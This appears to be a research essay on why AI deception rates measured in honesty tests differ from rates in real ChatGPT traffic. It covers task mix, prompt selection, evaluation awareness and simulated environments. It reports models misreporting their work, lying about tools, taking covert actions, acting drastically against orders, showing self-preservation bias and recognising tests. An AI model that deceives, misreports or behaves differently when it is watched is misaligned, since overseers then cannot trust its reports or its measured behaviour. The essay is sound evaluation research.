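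Finally, the conversations were different. The card used traffic from before the release, and Williams and colleagues used conversations from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, which includes the holidays. OpenAI doesn't say whether the earlier sample contained file attachments.

A model's rate can vary substantially depending on when it is measured. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates across all their categories, including disallowed content, and found that the median variation during one model's time in use was larger than the median change from one model to the next. The largest changes, however, were between models. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions while they were in use, so changes in what users asked were not the only cause of the variation during that time.

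I suspect the categories and graders explain more of the difference than the dates do, because a change of season would have to affect many kinds of deception at once to produce a gap this large. The published figures aren't enough to confirm this, but OpenAI could test it by running the same graders on both samples.

### How large the gap is

For the four models with an overall production rate, OpenAI also published rates from constructed tests. The figure in brackets is the test rate divided by the production rate:

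| Model | Production rate | Coding Deception | Browsing Broken Tools | Missing charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.8% | 47% (9.8x) | 61% (12.7x) | 87% (18.1x) |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 2.1% | 17% (8.1x) | 11% (5.2x) | 9% (4.3x) |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 7.7% | 17.6% (2.3x) | 9.4% (1.2x) | 34.1% (4.4x) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.6% | 25.6% (16x) | 9.1% (5.7x) | 54% (34x) |

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the last column uses the questions with lenient rules for answer format. With strict rules, the ratios are 4.5x and 56x.

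Every test rate is higher than the corresponding production rate, as expected, since the tests are designed to draw out deception. The ratio between the two varies widely across the four models, from barely above 1x to more than 50x. It ranges from about 10x to 18x for o3 and from about 4x to 8x for GPT-5.

From o3 to GPT-5, deception rates fell more in the tests than in production. The production rate fell by a factor of 2.3, while the coding rate fell by a factor of 2.8, the broken-browser rate by 5.5 and the missing-chart rate by 9.7. Deception therefore fell by about nine-tenths on the missing-chart test but by only a little over half in representative conversations. This fits the concern that GPT-5 had trained on obstacles much like those in the tests, but the production rate could also have fallen less because much of the deception in real conversations arises in situations the tests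 don't cover.

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the deception rate in production fell by a factor of 4.8, although the rates on the coding and missing-chart tests rose. The only test rate that clearly fell was for prompts resembling past deception in ChatGPT, which dropped by a factor of 2.2. For GPT-5.1, the rate on these prompts was 1.5 times the production rate, and only the browsing test came closer. For GPT-5.2, it was 3.4 times the production rate, and no other test came closer.

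GPT-5.1's ratio of 1.2x on the browsing test is particularly odd, since it means users encountered deception in ordinary conversations almost as often as testers who deliberately broke the browser. Calculator hacking may help explain this. A model can misuse a browser as a calculator only if the browser works, so a test with a broken browser can't detect this behavior, however common it is in real use. If so, GPT-5.1's ratio is low more because the test misses this behavior than because it is realistic.

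The production rate in each comparison is also open to dispute. The figures from Williams and colleagues imply that GPT-5.2's rate was at most 0.95%, which would raise its coding ratio from 16x to at least 27x and its browsing ratio from 5.7x to at least 9.5x. Their sample also contains no Codex traffic, so the coding comparison is between how often the model deceives during difficult programming work and how often it deceives people who are mostly doing something else.

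## Task mix and the selection of hard prompts

Real conversations involve broken tools and missing files far less often than honesty tests do, and that difference alone would produce a gap between the two deception rates. Researchers could calculate how much of the gap it explains if they knew how common each kind of task was in each setting and how often the model deceived on it.

### Splitting the gap in two

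The weighted sum that combines the coding test's 11 obstacles into one rate also works for production traffic, with types of task in place of obstacles:

overall rate = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …

Here each s is one type's share of the answers, and each r is the deception rate within that type. A test rate and a production rate can differ because the shares differ, the rates within types differ, or both.

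The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate these two causes in 1955. Demographers use it to tell, for example, whether one country has a higher death rate than another because its people are older or because people of the same age die more often there. Applied to deception, it gives two amounts for each type of task:

part due to shares = (test share − production share) × average of the two rates

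part due to rates = (test rate − production rate) × average of the two shares

The two parts, summed over all task types, equal the whole gap. The part due to shares arises because the test has a larger share of tasks on which the model tends to deceive. The part due to rates arises because the model deceives more often in the test than in real conversations on the same type of task. That might happen because the test's obstacles are harsher than real ones, or because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A grader that makes more mistakes in one setting would also add to this part.

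Here is an illustration that uses two published figures for GPT-5 Thinking, 17% on the coding test and 2.1% in production. Suppose that there are only two types of task, obstructed and unobstructed. The model deceives on 17% of obstructed tasks, in the test and in real use, and on 1% of all others. If x is the obstructed share of production traffic, then:

17x + 1(1 − x) = 2.1, so x = 1.1 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.07

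About 7% of the traffic would be obstructed, but it would produce more than half of all deceptive answers. The gap of 14.9 percentage points would come entirely from differences in the share of each type, because the example assumes that each type has the same deception rate in both settings.

The 1% deception rate on unobstructed tasks is invented, and the estimated share of obstructed tasks depends heavily on it. With a rate of 0.5%, the obstructed share would be about 10%, and with 2% it would be under 1%. If the model never deceived on unobstructed tasks, the share would be about 12%, the highest value that fits the two published figures.

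The split also depends on the assumption of equal rates. Suppose real obstacles are milder than the test's, so that the model deceives on only 10% of obstructed tasks in production. About 12% of production tasks would then have to be obstructed to give a production rate of 2.1%. The difference in obstructed shares would account for 11.0 points of the 14.9-point gap, and the difference in deception rates for the other 3.9. Both versions fit the published figures equally well. To find out which is closer to the truth, OpenAI would have to sort its production traffic by type of obstacle and measure the deception rate for each type.

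A split of this kind exists for another measure. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared its coding agent, Claude Code, with its chat and Cowork products. It rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. Differences in the mix of outputs explained only about a third of that gap. The other two thirds came from people delegating more when they asked for the same kind of output. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds in chat but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Because differences in task mix are easy to see, people can overestimate how much of a gap they cause.

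### How much of ChatGPT's use resembles the tests

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts from May 2024 to June 2025. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation 3% and data analysis 0.4%. Nearly 80% of use was practical guidance, writing or looking for information. Technical help as a whole fell from 12% of messages to around 5% within a year, perhaps because programmers had moved to coding agents and other tools outside ChatGPT.

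Coding tasks with an obstacle must therefore be rare in this traffic. Even if a quarter of programming messages involved an obstacle, those messages would make up only about 1% of the total. At a deception rate of 17%, they would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the production deception rate.

Programming probably makes up a larger share of the conversations that OpenAI graded than of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues counted. Their count covered every model on consumer plans, while the published production rates cover only reasoning models, which tend to get harder questions. But even if programming were three times as common in the graded conversations, the same calculation would give only about half a percentage point.

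Most of the 7% in the illustration would have to come from other kinds of task. Search is a good candidate, because looking for information grew from 14% to 24% of messages over the year, and a question about a current event or a product often needs a working search tool. Multimedia grew from 2% to just over 7%, but that category includes requests to create images as well as questions about them.

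It's also possible that much real deception involves no obstacle of this sort. In GPT-5.4's live traffic, fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty made up half of the sum of the deception categories. A model can do either when it's unsure of the answer to an ordinary question. Misrepresented work and lies about tools, which the coding and browsing tests are most likely to provoke, made up 41%.

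Overall, ChatGPT use hasn't changed much since. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the most common uses in the second quarter of 2026, with multimedia at 7.8%. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, says these figures probably underrepresent business and technical use because they exclude enterprise accounts and Codex. The live samples behind GPT-5.4's production rates had the same exclusions.

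Other companies' products have a different mix. In a March report, Anthropic (2026) found that 35% of conversations on Claude.ai involved tasks associated with computer and mathematical occupations. This figure isn't quite comparable with ChatGPT's 4.2%, because Anthropic sorted conversations by occupation and the ChatGPT study sorted them by topic, but the difference is too large for definitions alone to explain.

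Suppose two models both deceive on 3% of coding tasks and 1% of all other tasks. If coding makes up 4.2% of the first model's use and 35% of the second's, their overall deception rates in production would be about 1.1% and 1.7%. The second model would appear less honest, although both deceive at the same rate on each type of task. A fair comparison would apply each model's rates by task type to the same mix of tasks, as demographers do when they compare death rates between countries with older and younger populations.

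### Prompts chosen because earlier models failed

A tester can also raise the failure rate by choosing the hardest examples of the same type of task. Challenging Prompts, the real prompts that earlier models had handled badly, suggest how large this effect can be. OpenAI introduced them after its models had scored nearly full marks on an older set.

Williams and colleagues list the failure rates on these prompts next to production rates. The categories are all kinds of disallowed content. OpenAI hasn't published the same pairing, category by category, for deception. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

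| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 production answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331x |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234x |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61x |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146x |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 276x |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182x |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351x |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
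| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

GPT-5.4 failed on about a fifth of the harassment prompts but in only 63 of 100,000 production answers, a ratio of about 330. A large ratio is expected because most conversations have nothing to do with harassment. If the model failed equally often on real prompts as hard as these, they could make up at most about one in 330 messages, or 0.3% of traffic, because a larger share would produce more than 63 failures per 100,000 answers.

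The same reasoning gave the limit of about 12% for obstructed tasks in the illustration. Few users ask ChatGPT for abuse, but anyone can ask it something it doesn't know. This is probably one reason the ratios for deception, about 1x to 56x, are so much smaller than these.

The ratio of the test failure rate to the production failure rate varies by a factor of 20 between categories. Violence has the second-highest failure rate on the test and the fifth-highest in production, while sexual content ranks third on the test and first in production. For harassment alone, the ratio fell from about 750 for GPT-5 to 420 for GPT-5.1, then settled near 330 for the next two models. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a failure rate of 17.8% on the test and a pre-release estimate of about 56 per 100,000 answers, a ratio of about 320.

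OpenAI uses a fixed factor to convert one test result into an estimate for ordinary use. The test measures bias by comparing the model's answers to users with typically male and typically female names. It uses more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed a lot of bias. OpenAI describes these prompts as an order of magnitude more difficult than ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by 10. For the disallowed content in the table, dividing by 10 would have given estimates 6 to 120 times the production rate. Dividing by 10 may be about right for bias, but OpenAI gives no production measurement to check it against.

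Extremism is the reverse case. GPT-5.4 didn't fail on any of the extremism prompts, yet graders flagged 4.6 of every 100,000 production answers, or about 32 in the whole sample. Some of the 32 may be grader mistakes. The test may also be too small to detect occasional failures. The cards don't give the number of prompts, but if there were 40, a model that fails 7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 also had perfect scores, but OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 failed on 7.5% of the prompts, which would be 3 out of 40.

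A larger test wouldn't help if the failures now come from kinds of prompt the test leaves out. Non-violent wrongdoing may be an example. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate in this category fell from 7.7% to zero on the test, but only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 in production. At that production rate, GPT-5.4 would have given about 80 failing answers in the sample.

These test scores can differ widely for the same model from one system card to the next. Williams and colleagues took the 7.7% for GPT-5.2 from the GPT-5.4 system card. In the GPT-5.5 card, seven weeks later, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a failure rate of 0.7%. For hate, the two figures for GPT-5.2 are 2.1% and 7.3%. GPT-5.4 has 5.7% in both cards, so it did worse than GPT-5.2 by the first figure and better by the second. In production, hate more than doubled. OpenAI warns that scores for older models may vary slightly because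 it uses their latest versions. The change from 7.7% to 0.7% is much larger than that, and a revised grader or set of prompts seems a more likely cause.

### Why old failures can flatter a new model

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model fails half the time on 1,000 prompts and 5% of the time on another 10,000, so running it once on each prompt produces about 500 failures from each group. If a developer collects those 1,000 failed prompts and runs the same model on them again, it fails only about 275 times (250 + 25), because many of the original failures were due to chance.

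Suppose a developer tests a new model on 1,000 prompts chosen because the old model failed on all of them. If the new model is exactly as good as the old one, it will fail about 275 times, as the old model would if it were run again. The new model will look much better because it is being compared with the old model's original 1,000 failures. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean.

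Rerunning the old model and comparing the new model with that second result removes the illusion. OpenAI seems to do this, since it takes older models' scores from the latest versions of those models.

A rerun can't correct for differences in the models' weaknesses. Suppose an old model and a new one each always fail on 100 of 10,000 prompts and never on the rest, but only 20 of the failed prompts are the same. Both fail 1% of the time overall. On a test built from the old model's failures, the old model fails 100% of the time and the new one 20%. That test also omits the 80 prompts that only the new model fails. On a test built from the new model's failures, the rates are reversed.

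Challenging Prompts seems to have overstated the improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 in this way. GPT-5.2 did better on the test in all eight categories where either model had failed, and in each one the failure rate improved by a larger factor on the test than in production. For hate, it fell by a factor of 7.6 on the test and 2.1 in production. For sexual content involving minors, the factors were 9.7 and 1.3. In three categories the production rate rose, most of all for sexual content, from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. With the revised scores from the GPT-5.5 card, the improvement is still larger on the test in seven of the eight categories.

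The test doesn't always favour the newer model. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on it in all eight categories, although its production rate was lower in four of them.

The explanation depends on which models produced the failures OpenAI collected, and OpenAI doesn't say. If they came from models older than GPT-5, there is no obvious reason for the set to favour GPT-5.2 over GPT-5.1, and training on similar prompts would better explain the larger gains on the test. If some came from GPT-5.1, the set would be biased against that model, which would fit both changes.

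This problem affects most of the honesty tests less, because OpenAI selected types of obstacles rather than individual failures. The exception is the set of prompts resembling past deception in ChatGPT. But from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the deception rate in production fell even further than the rate on that set, so the choice of prompts probably didn't cause the improvement.

Developers could avoid the bias by collecting failures from both models in a comparison, or by choosing prompts by topic and difficulty without looking at how any model answered. The resulting test could still be much harder than ordinary use.

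### How much production rates move on their own

The task mix in a production sample changes over time, even though nobody selects the sample for difficulty. This may be one reason deception rates typically varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues based that comparison on weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They excluded weeks with less than half the usual number of conversations. They also excluded GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its time in use.

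Some of the weekly variation must be chance. GPT-5.2's sample had about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. At its self-harm rate of 5 per 100,000, graders would flag one or two answers in a typical week, and a week with none or four would not be surprising. They would flag about 72 answers for fabricated facts, and chance alone could produce anywhere from about 55 to 90. A doubling of the weekly rate is therefore much less likely to be chance for fabricated facts than for self-harm.

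What people ask for also changes quickly. Anthropic found that personal use of Claude's chat and Cowork products rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Calculating a deception rate over a full week would average out the weekend change but not the tax season. Anthropic didn't measure deception in these conversations, so it is unknown how these changes affect the rate in real use.

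Williams and colleagues measured more directly how much the conversations matter. They had GPT-5.4 write the next answer in conversations from GPT-5.2's time in use and in conversations from its own, using the same simulated environment for both. The rate in the category that changed the most differed by a factor of only about 2.5 between the two sets. Their worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by much more than that, mainly because the simulated environment didn't match the real one.

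The factor of 2.5 includes the effects of two differences between the sets of conversations. Users may have asked for different things in March than in December and January, and a different model had written the earlier answers. Together, these had far less effect than deliberate selection did for harassment, where the ratio was 330. They also can't explain why GPT-5 Thinking's coding rate was 8 times its production rate.

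A factor of 2.5 is still large compared with the differences between successive models. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, only three of the eight deception categories changed by more than that: lying about tools, calculator hacking and needless requests for confirmation. Differences between the conversations will have affected most categories less than the worst one, but a developer that wants to detect a 20% change needs to keep the conversations as similar as it can.

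Williams and colleagues drew conversations for their forecasts from a long period, hoping to cover more kinds of use. After looking at the weekly rates, they thought the most recent conversations might have been a better choice. They also warn against relying on their results when a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't. If ChatGPT gained the ability to book flights, for example, last month's conversations would contain few chances for it to claim a booking it never made.

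## Prompt realism and whether models recognise tests

A model can behave differently in a test than in real use for two reasons. It may recognise that it is being tested. Or the simulated environment may work differently from the real one, which can change the model's behaviour even if it doesn't suspect a test.

### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2, using transcripts from real ChatGPT conversations, a deployment simulation and various conventional tests. The conventional tests included some for scheming, which check whether a model will covertly act against its developers' intentions, and others for reward hacking, some of which used impossible coding tasks.

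They used three measures. In the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete transcript and judged whether it came from real traffic or a test. In the second, a monitor checked the model's chain of thought for explicit statements that it was in a test. In the third, a monitor looked for metagaming. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) defines this as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given. A model that reasons about whether hidden checks will run on its code is metagaming, even if it never concludes that the task is a test.

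| Source of transcripts | Detector chose "test" | Reasoning mentioned being in a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

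The detector correctly identified between 98.9 and 100% of transcripts from each conventional test as tests. Its reasoning suggests it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were informally trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

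Unlike a model in the middle of a task, the detector saw the whole transcript and knew from the question that it might come from a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats this kind of measure as close to an upper limit on awareness, and spontaneous remarks as a lower limit. For GPT-5.2 on scheming tests, the upper limit is almost 100% and the lower limit is about 27%.

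The 26.8% also comes almost entirely from one of the 15 datasets in the scheming tests. About 6,000 of the 10,000 runs came from "Sabotage safety eval", where GPT-5.2 mentioned being in a test 43.7% of the time. It did so in about 1.8% of runs across the other 14 datasets, and never in eight of them, including "Lying Devin" and "Broken promises", which sound closest to the honesty tests described earlier. Weighting all 15 datasets equally would lower the average to about 4.5%.

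GPT-5.2 may rarely mention testing when it takes an honesty test, but it may still notice that it is being tested. The detector identified every "Lying Devin" transcript as a test, and the model engaged in metagaming in about 20% of them. The experiment doesn't appear to include OpenAI's broken-browser or missing-chart tests, so it doesn't directly measure awareness in the tests that produced the published deception rates.

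Some suspicion would also arise in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by other features of the scenario. If a test question refers to a chart that isn't attached, a model might suspect a trick, as it might when a real user forgets the attachment. That suspicion doesn't bias an estimate of how often the model deceives when charts are missing. A suspicious system prompt or an implausible tool would bias the estimate, because real users would never encounter them.

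### Why recognition would usually hide part of the gap

Deception rates are higher in tests than in production, and the usual worry about evaluation awareness can't explain that gap. The worry is that models behave better when they think someone is checking, which would lower test rates and make the gap look smaller than it is.

Let p be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, a its deception rate in those runs, and u its deception rate on the same tasks when it takes them for real. Then:

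test rate = (1 − p) × u + p × a

GPT-5 Thinking had a deception rate of 17% in the coding test and 2.1% in production. In Apollo Research's own tests, GPT-5 voiced awareness of an alignment test in 14.4% of runs. Suppose the model recognised OpenAI's coding test at the same rate and never deceived when it did. Its deception rate in the remaining runs would then be 17 ÷ 0.856, or about 20%, and the gap between test and production would grow from 15 to 18 percentage points. If it recognised the test in 48% of runs, its deception rate in the rest would be about 33%. If it recognised the test in every run, there would be no runs left from which to estimate that rate.

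The formula also limits how much of the gap recognition could explain if it increased deception instead of reducing it. Suppose that GPT-5 deceived on only 2.1% of the coding tasks it took to be real. If it recognised the test in 14.4% of runs and deceived in every one of them, the test rate would be about 16%, slightly less than the 17% OpenAI measured. If it recognised the test in 48% of runs, it would need to deceive in only 33% of them to reach the measured rate. Recognition could therefore account for the whole gap only if it were much more common than the model's remarks suggest or had an extreme effect on its behaviour.

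Recognition is a more serious problem for comparisons between models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the share of alignment tests in which o3 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over a part of its reinforcement learning that contained no alignment tasks. If a later model recognises tests more often and behaves better when it does, its deception rate in tests can fall while its behaviour in real use stays the same. OpenAI's training against scheming cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but the company cautioned that greater awareness of tests might have affected the results.

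### When recognition could raise a test rate

A model can recognise a test but misjudge what the tester wants. In *metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that correctly identifies an alignment test but concludes that it will score best by following every instruction, including the dangerous ones. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion with the same title describes models that go through "incredible feats of mental gymnastics" to decide that a misaligned action is what the developers wanted. In a coding test, a model might similarly decide that a confident report of success will earn the best grade.

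*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may misbehave because they detect that AI safety researchers are hoping for an interesting result. When asked whether an interaction was a test or real use, models classified it as a test 15 to 55% of the time, even when told they were talking to real users. Prompts written in the style of AI researchers, with technical vocabulary and citations, raised that share by 13 to 27 percentage points.

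This shows that labelling a prompt "this is real" doesn't convince models, and that a researcher's prose style can reveal a test. It's weaker evidence that models misbehave to please researchers, because Baek and colleagues didn't measure whether deception rose with suspicion. A model that has to choose between "test" and "real" may also choose "test" even if it hadn't considered that possibility during an ordinary task. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a scheming model might not act on every sign of a test.

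A model might also be less honest if it thinks that nothing around it is real. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute incident report about agents that were acting on the real internet but repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence to the contrary. Their suspicion was mistaken, but in a real test the same reasoning could make a false report seem harmless.

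Taraz and colleagues' own test shows that models can often suspect a test and still often deceive. AI agents had to assign work in a simulated company, where two employees had privately refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them. An agent that tried to protect its employee had to justify its choice without revealing the real reason. Of 135 such agents running on open-weight models, 107 gave a false reason or presented a true but minor consideration as the real one. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

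### What correlations can show

Apollo Research looked for a link between test awareness and deception in GPT-5. Its initial results fit the common worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. GPT-5 voiced awareness of an alignment test in 14.4% of all runs, but in only 7.2% of runs with a covert action. On those figures, it took covert actions about half as often when it voiced awareness as it did overall.

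This pattern can arise even if awareness has no effect. Suppose one test is obviously artificial and seldom tempts a model to deceive, while another looks ordinary and often does. Pooling them will make awareness appear to prevent deception, because most of the aware runs come from the first test. Apollo Research found that such differences between environments explained its result, and that there was no consistent correlation within single environments. The Impossible Coding Task had contributed to the original pattern because models showed little awareness in it and, under the earlier definition, took covert actions at a very high rate.

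In one environment, Covert Rule Violation, GPT-5 was more likely to break the rule in runs where it voiced awareness of being tested (r = 0.27). Apollo Research noticed that the model also reasoned much more about the ethical conflict in those runs. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention testing, so it may explain the correlation even if awareness didn't cause the violations.

A broader measure, any reasoning about how the task would be graded, showed the opposite pattern even in the pooled data. Such reasoning appeared in 72% of runs with covert actions, compared with 48% of all runs. This gap, too, could reflect differences between environments.

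Changes during o3's training are also hard to interpret. Between a late stage of its capabilities training and release, metagaming in the Log Falsification test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test that gave the model a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Metagaming and misbehaviour moved together in both tests, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that models behave well because they recognise tests. But the training between those two points changed much else about the model, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that the model may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about grading.

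### Experiments that change realism or awareness

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making the same tests more realistic and seeing how behaviour changes. Ahlqvist and colleagues did this with Petri, software in which an AI model called the auditor invents a scenario and simulates both the user and the tools while the model under test responds. For each move, the auditor drafted four versions. A copy of the model under test pointed out what made them look artificial, the auditor revised them, and the copy chose the one most like real use.

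They measured realism by asking a copy of the tested model whether a test transcript or a real one was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, it would choose the test about 50% of the time. The share of comparisons in which it chose the test rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The models also said less often that they were being tested, though GPT-5.5 had rarely said so to begin with.

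In the more realistic scenarios, overall misbehaviour rose for both Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in the original tests was drastic action, such as alerting a regulator against orders. The more realistic scenarios had less pressure and more people to consult, so GPT-5.5 had less reason to act alone.

The results for misreporting are more relevant to deception. Opus 4.8 scored at least 5 out of 10 on some form of misreporting in 14 of just under 150 tests, up from 5, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 17, up from 11. In one case, Opus 4.8 told a director that it had sent a compliance notice to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. The category also includes skipping a required approval, so it doesn't measure only deception, and the two AI judges disagreed most about that behaviour.

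Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.8 misreported more in the realistic tests because they were longer and involved more elaborate work, which gave the model more actions to misreport. The increase would also fit the explanation that realism exposes deception that test awareness had suppressed. The share of Opus 4.8's tests that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 6% to 46%. GPT-5.5's tests became even longer, with 72% reaching the limit, but its misreporting didn't rise. Longer tasks may create opportunities for false reports that only some models take.

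Greater realism can also lower the rate of misbehaviour that a test measures. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work by Lindner and colleagues on Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. The effect of realism therefore depends on whether the original test was recognisable as a test, pushed the model towards misbehaviour or left out situations in which misbehaviour occurs.

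Researchers can better isolate the effect of test awareness by keeping the prompt the same and changing the model's internal activity, a technique called steering. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B towards test awareness lowered its measured self-preservation bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. Steering it away from awareness had almost no effect, perhaps because the model showed signs of awareness in only 0.8% of answers without steering.

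That result fits the idea that models behave better when they recognise a test. But the experiment covered only one model and measured self-preservation bias, not deception. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also warns that strong steering can degrade a model's overall performance, which might explain part of the fall. None of the studies described here ran a comparable experiment on an honesty test, which would measure how often a model lies about a broken tool with awareness turned up, turned down and left alone.

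### When the simulated environment behaves differently

A simulation can go wrong even when it looks realistic. In calculator hacking, for example, a model does arithmetic in its browser tool and then behaves as though it had searched the web.

Williams and colleagues used conversations from when GPT-5.2 was in use to forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers. After GPT-5.4's release, they found a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times as high. In a sample of 700,000 answers, those rates would give roughly 12 and 250 cases, a difference too large for chance to explain.

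To find the cause, they compared live traffic with their simulated run on conversations from GPT-5.4's own time in use. That run used the right model and the right conversations, so any remaining difference from live traffic had to come from the environment or from the way they sampled answers. They could then split the total error:

forecast error = environment error × error from the source conversations

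The error from the source conversations was at most about 2.5x in any category. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 21 ÷ 2.5, or about 8. If the two errors partly cancelled out, the environment error was even larger.

Evaluation awareness is an unlikely explanation. The detector rated GPT-5.2's simulated conversations no more test-like than its real ones, and the model's reasoning mentioned testing even less often. Those measurements are for GPT-5.2 and the forecast was for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI built both simulations the same way. A simulation can apparently resemble real use closely and still give an inaccurate estimate of how often a model deceives.

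Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was their method of generating answers, which differed from ChatGPT's in production. They say they have since fixed this. For lying about tools, the forecast was still close to the live rate, at 198 per 100,000 compared with 207. A fault in the environment can thus hide one kind of deception almost completely while barely affecting another that involves the same sort of tools.

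### Making simulated tools more realistic

Even with that fault fixed, a simulation still has to supply believable results when a model calls a tool. This is particularly hard with coding agents, because they may call hundreds of tools in one task and each call can depend on what earlier ones changed.

Williams and colleagues studied this using about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5 redid the last part of tasks that GPT-5.4 had carried out, while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had the aids listed earlier, including the original conversation and a copy of the code. It could return the original result if GPT-5.5 made the same tool call as GPT-5.4, or adapt that result if the call was slightly different.

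Williams and colleagues measured realism by giving a GPT-5.4-based judge the shared beginning of a task and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and having it pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to chance. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits added up. In a similar comparison for the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI found that the judge chose the original 52.5% of the time.

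A score near 50% means that this judge couldn't tell the endings apart. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots, although Williams and colleagues tried to keep the test from being too easy by improving the judge's instructions along with the simulator's. They also tested the simulation more directly by having GPT-5.4 redo its own tasks with simulated tools. It misbehaved in each category about as often as it had with the real tools.

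The simulation is probably least reliable when a new model takes a different approach from the old one, because the original transcript contains fewer results to copy and the simulator has to generate more of them itself. New forms of deception are also most likely to appear when a model takes a new approach. For example, calculator hacking was new with GPT-5.1, so no earlier transcript could have shown how the browser would respond to it.

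The results for coding tools also don't show that OpenAI has solved the problem for browsing in ChatGPT. Even in the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported meaningful differences between GPT-5.4's live and simulated deception rates on the same kind of traffic. OpenAI later forecast no calculator hacking for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its simulation had missed about 95% of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, so the forecast is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI's changes fixed the simulation.

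## Whether a classifier carries over from tests to traffic

A grader's mistakes can widen or narrow the gap between test and production rates, even if the model behaves the same way in both. OpenAI used a monitor to measure how often GPT-5 Thinking was deceptive in production, and checked that monitor on an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations. It estimated the monitor's precision at 81%, meaning about four in five flagged answers were really deceptive, and its recall at 84%, meaning it caught about five in six deceptive answers. The monitor then flagged 2.1% of the model's answers in representative conversations.

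Neither estimate necessarily holds for real conversations. Precision is the less likely of the two to carry over, because it depends on how common deception is as well as on the grader.

### From flagged answers to deceptive answers

If prevalence is the true share of deceptive answers, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that the grader wrongly flags, then:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

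The precision of a grader with 84% recall and a 1% false-positive rate depends on how many of the answers are deceptive. If half of 1,000 answers are deceptive, it catches 420 of them and wrongly flags 5 honest ones, so its precision is 99%. If only 20 are deceptive, it catches about 17 and wrongly flags about 10 honest ones, so its precision falls to 63%. The grader's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are more honest answers to flag wrongly and fewer deceptive ones to catch.

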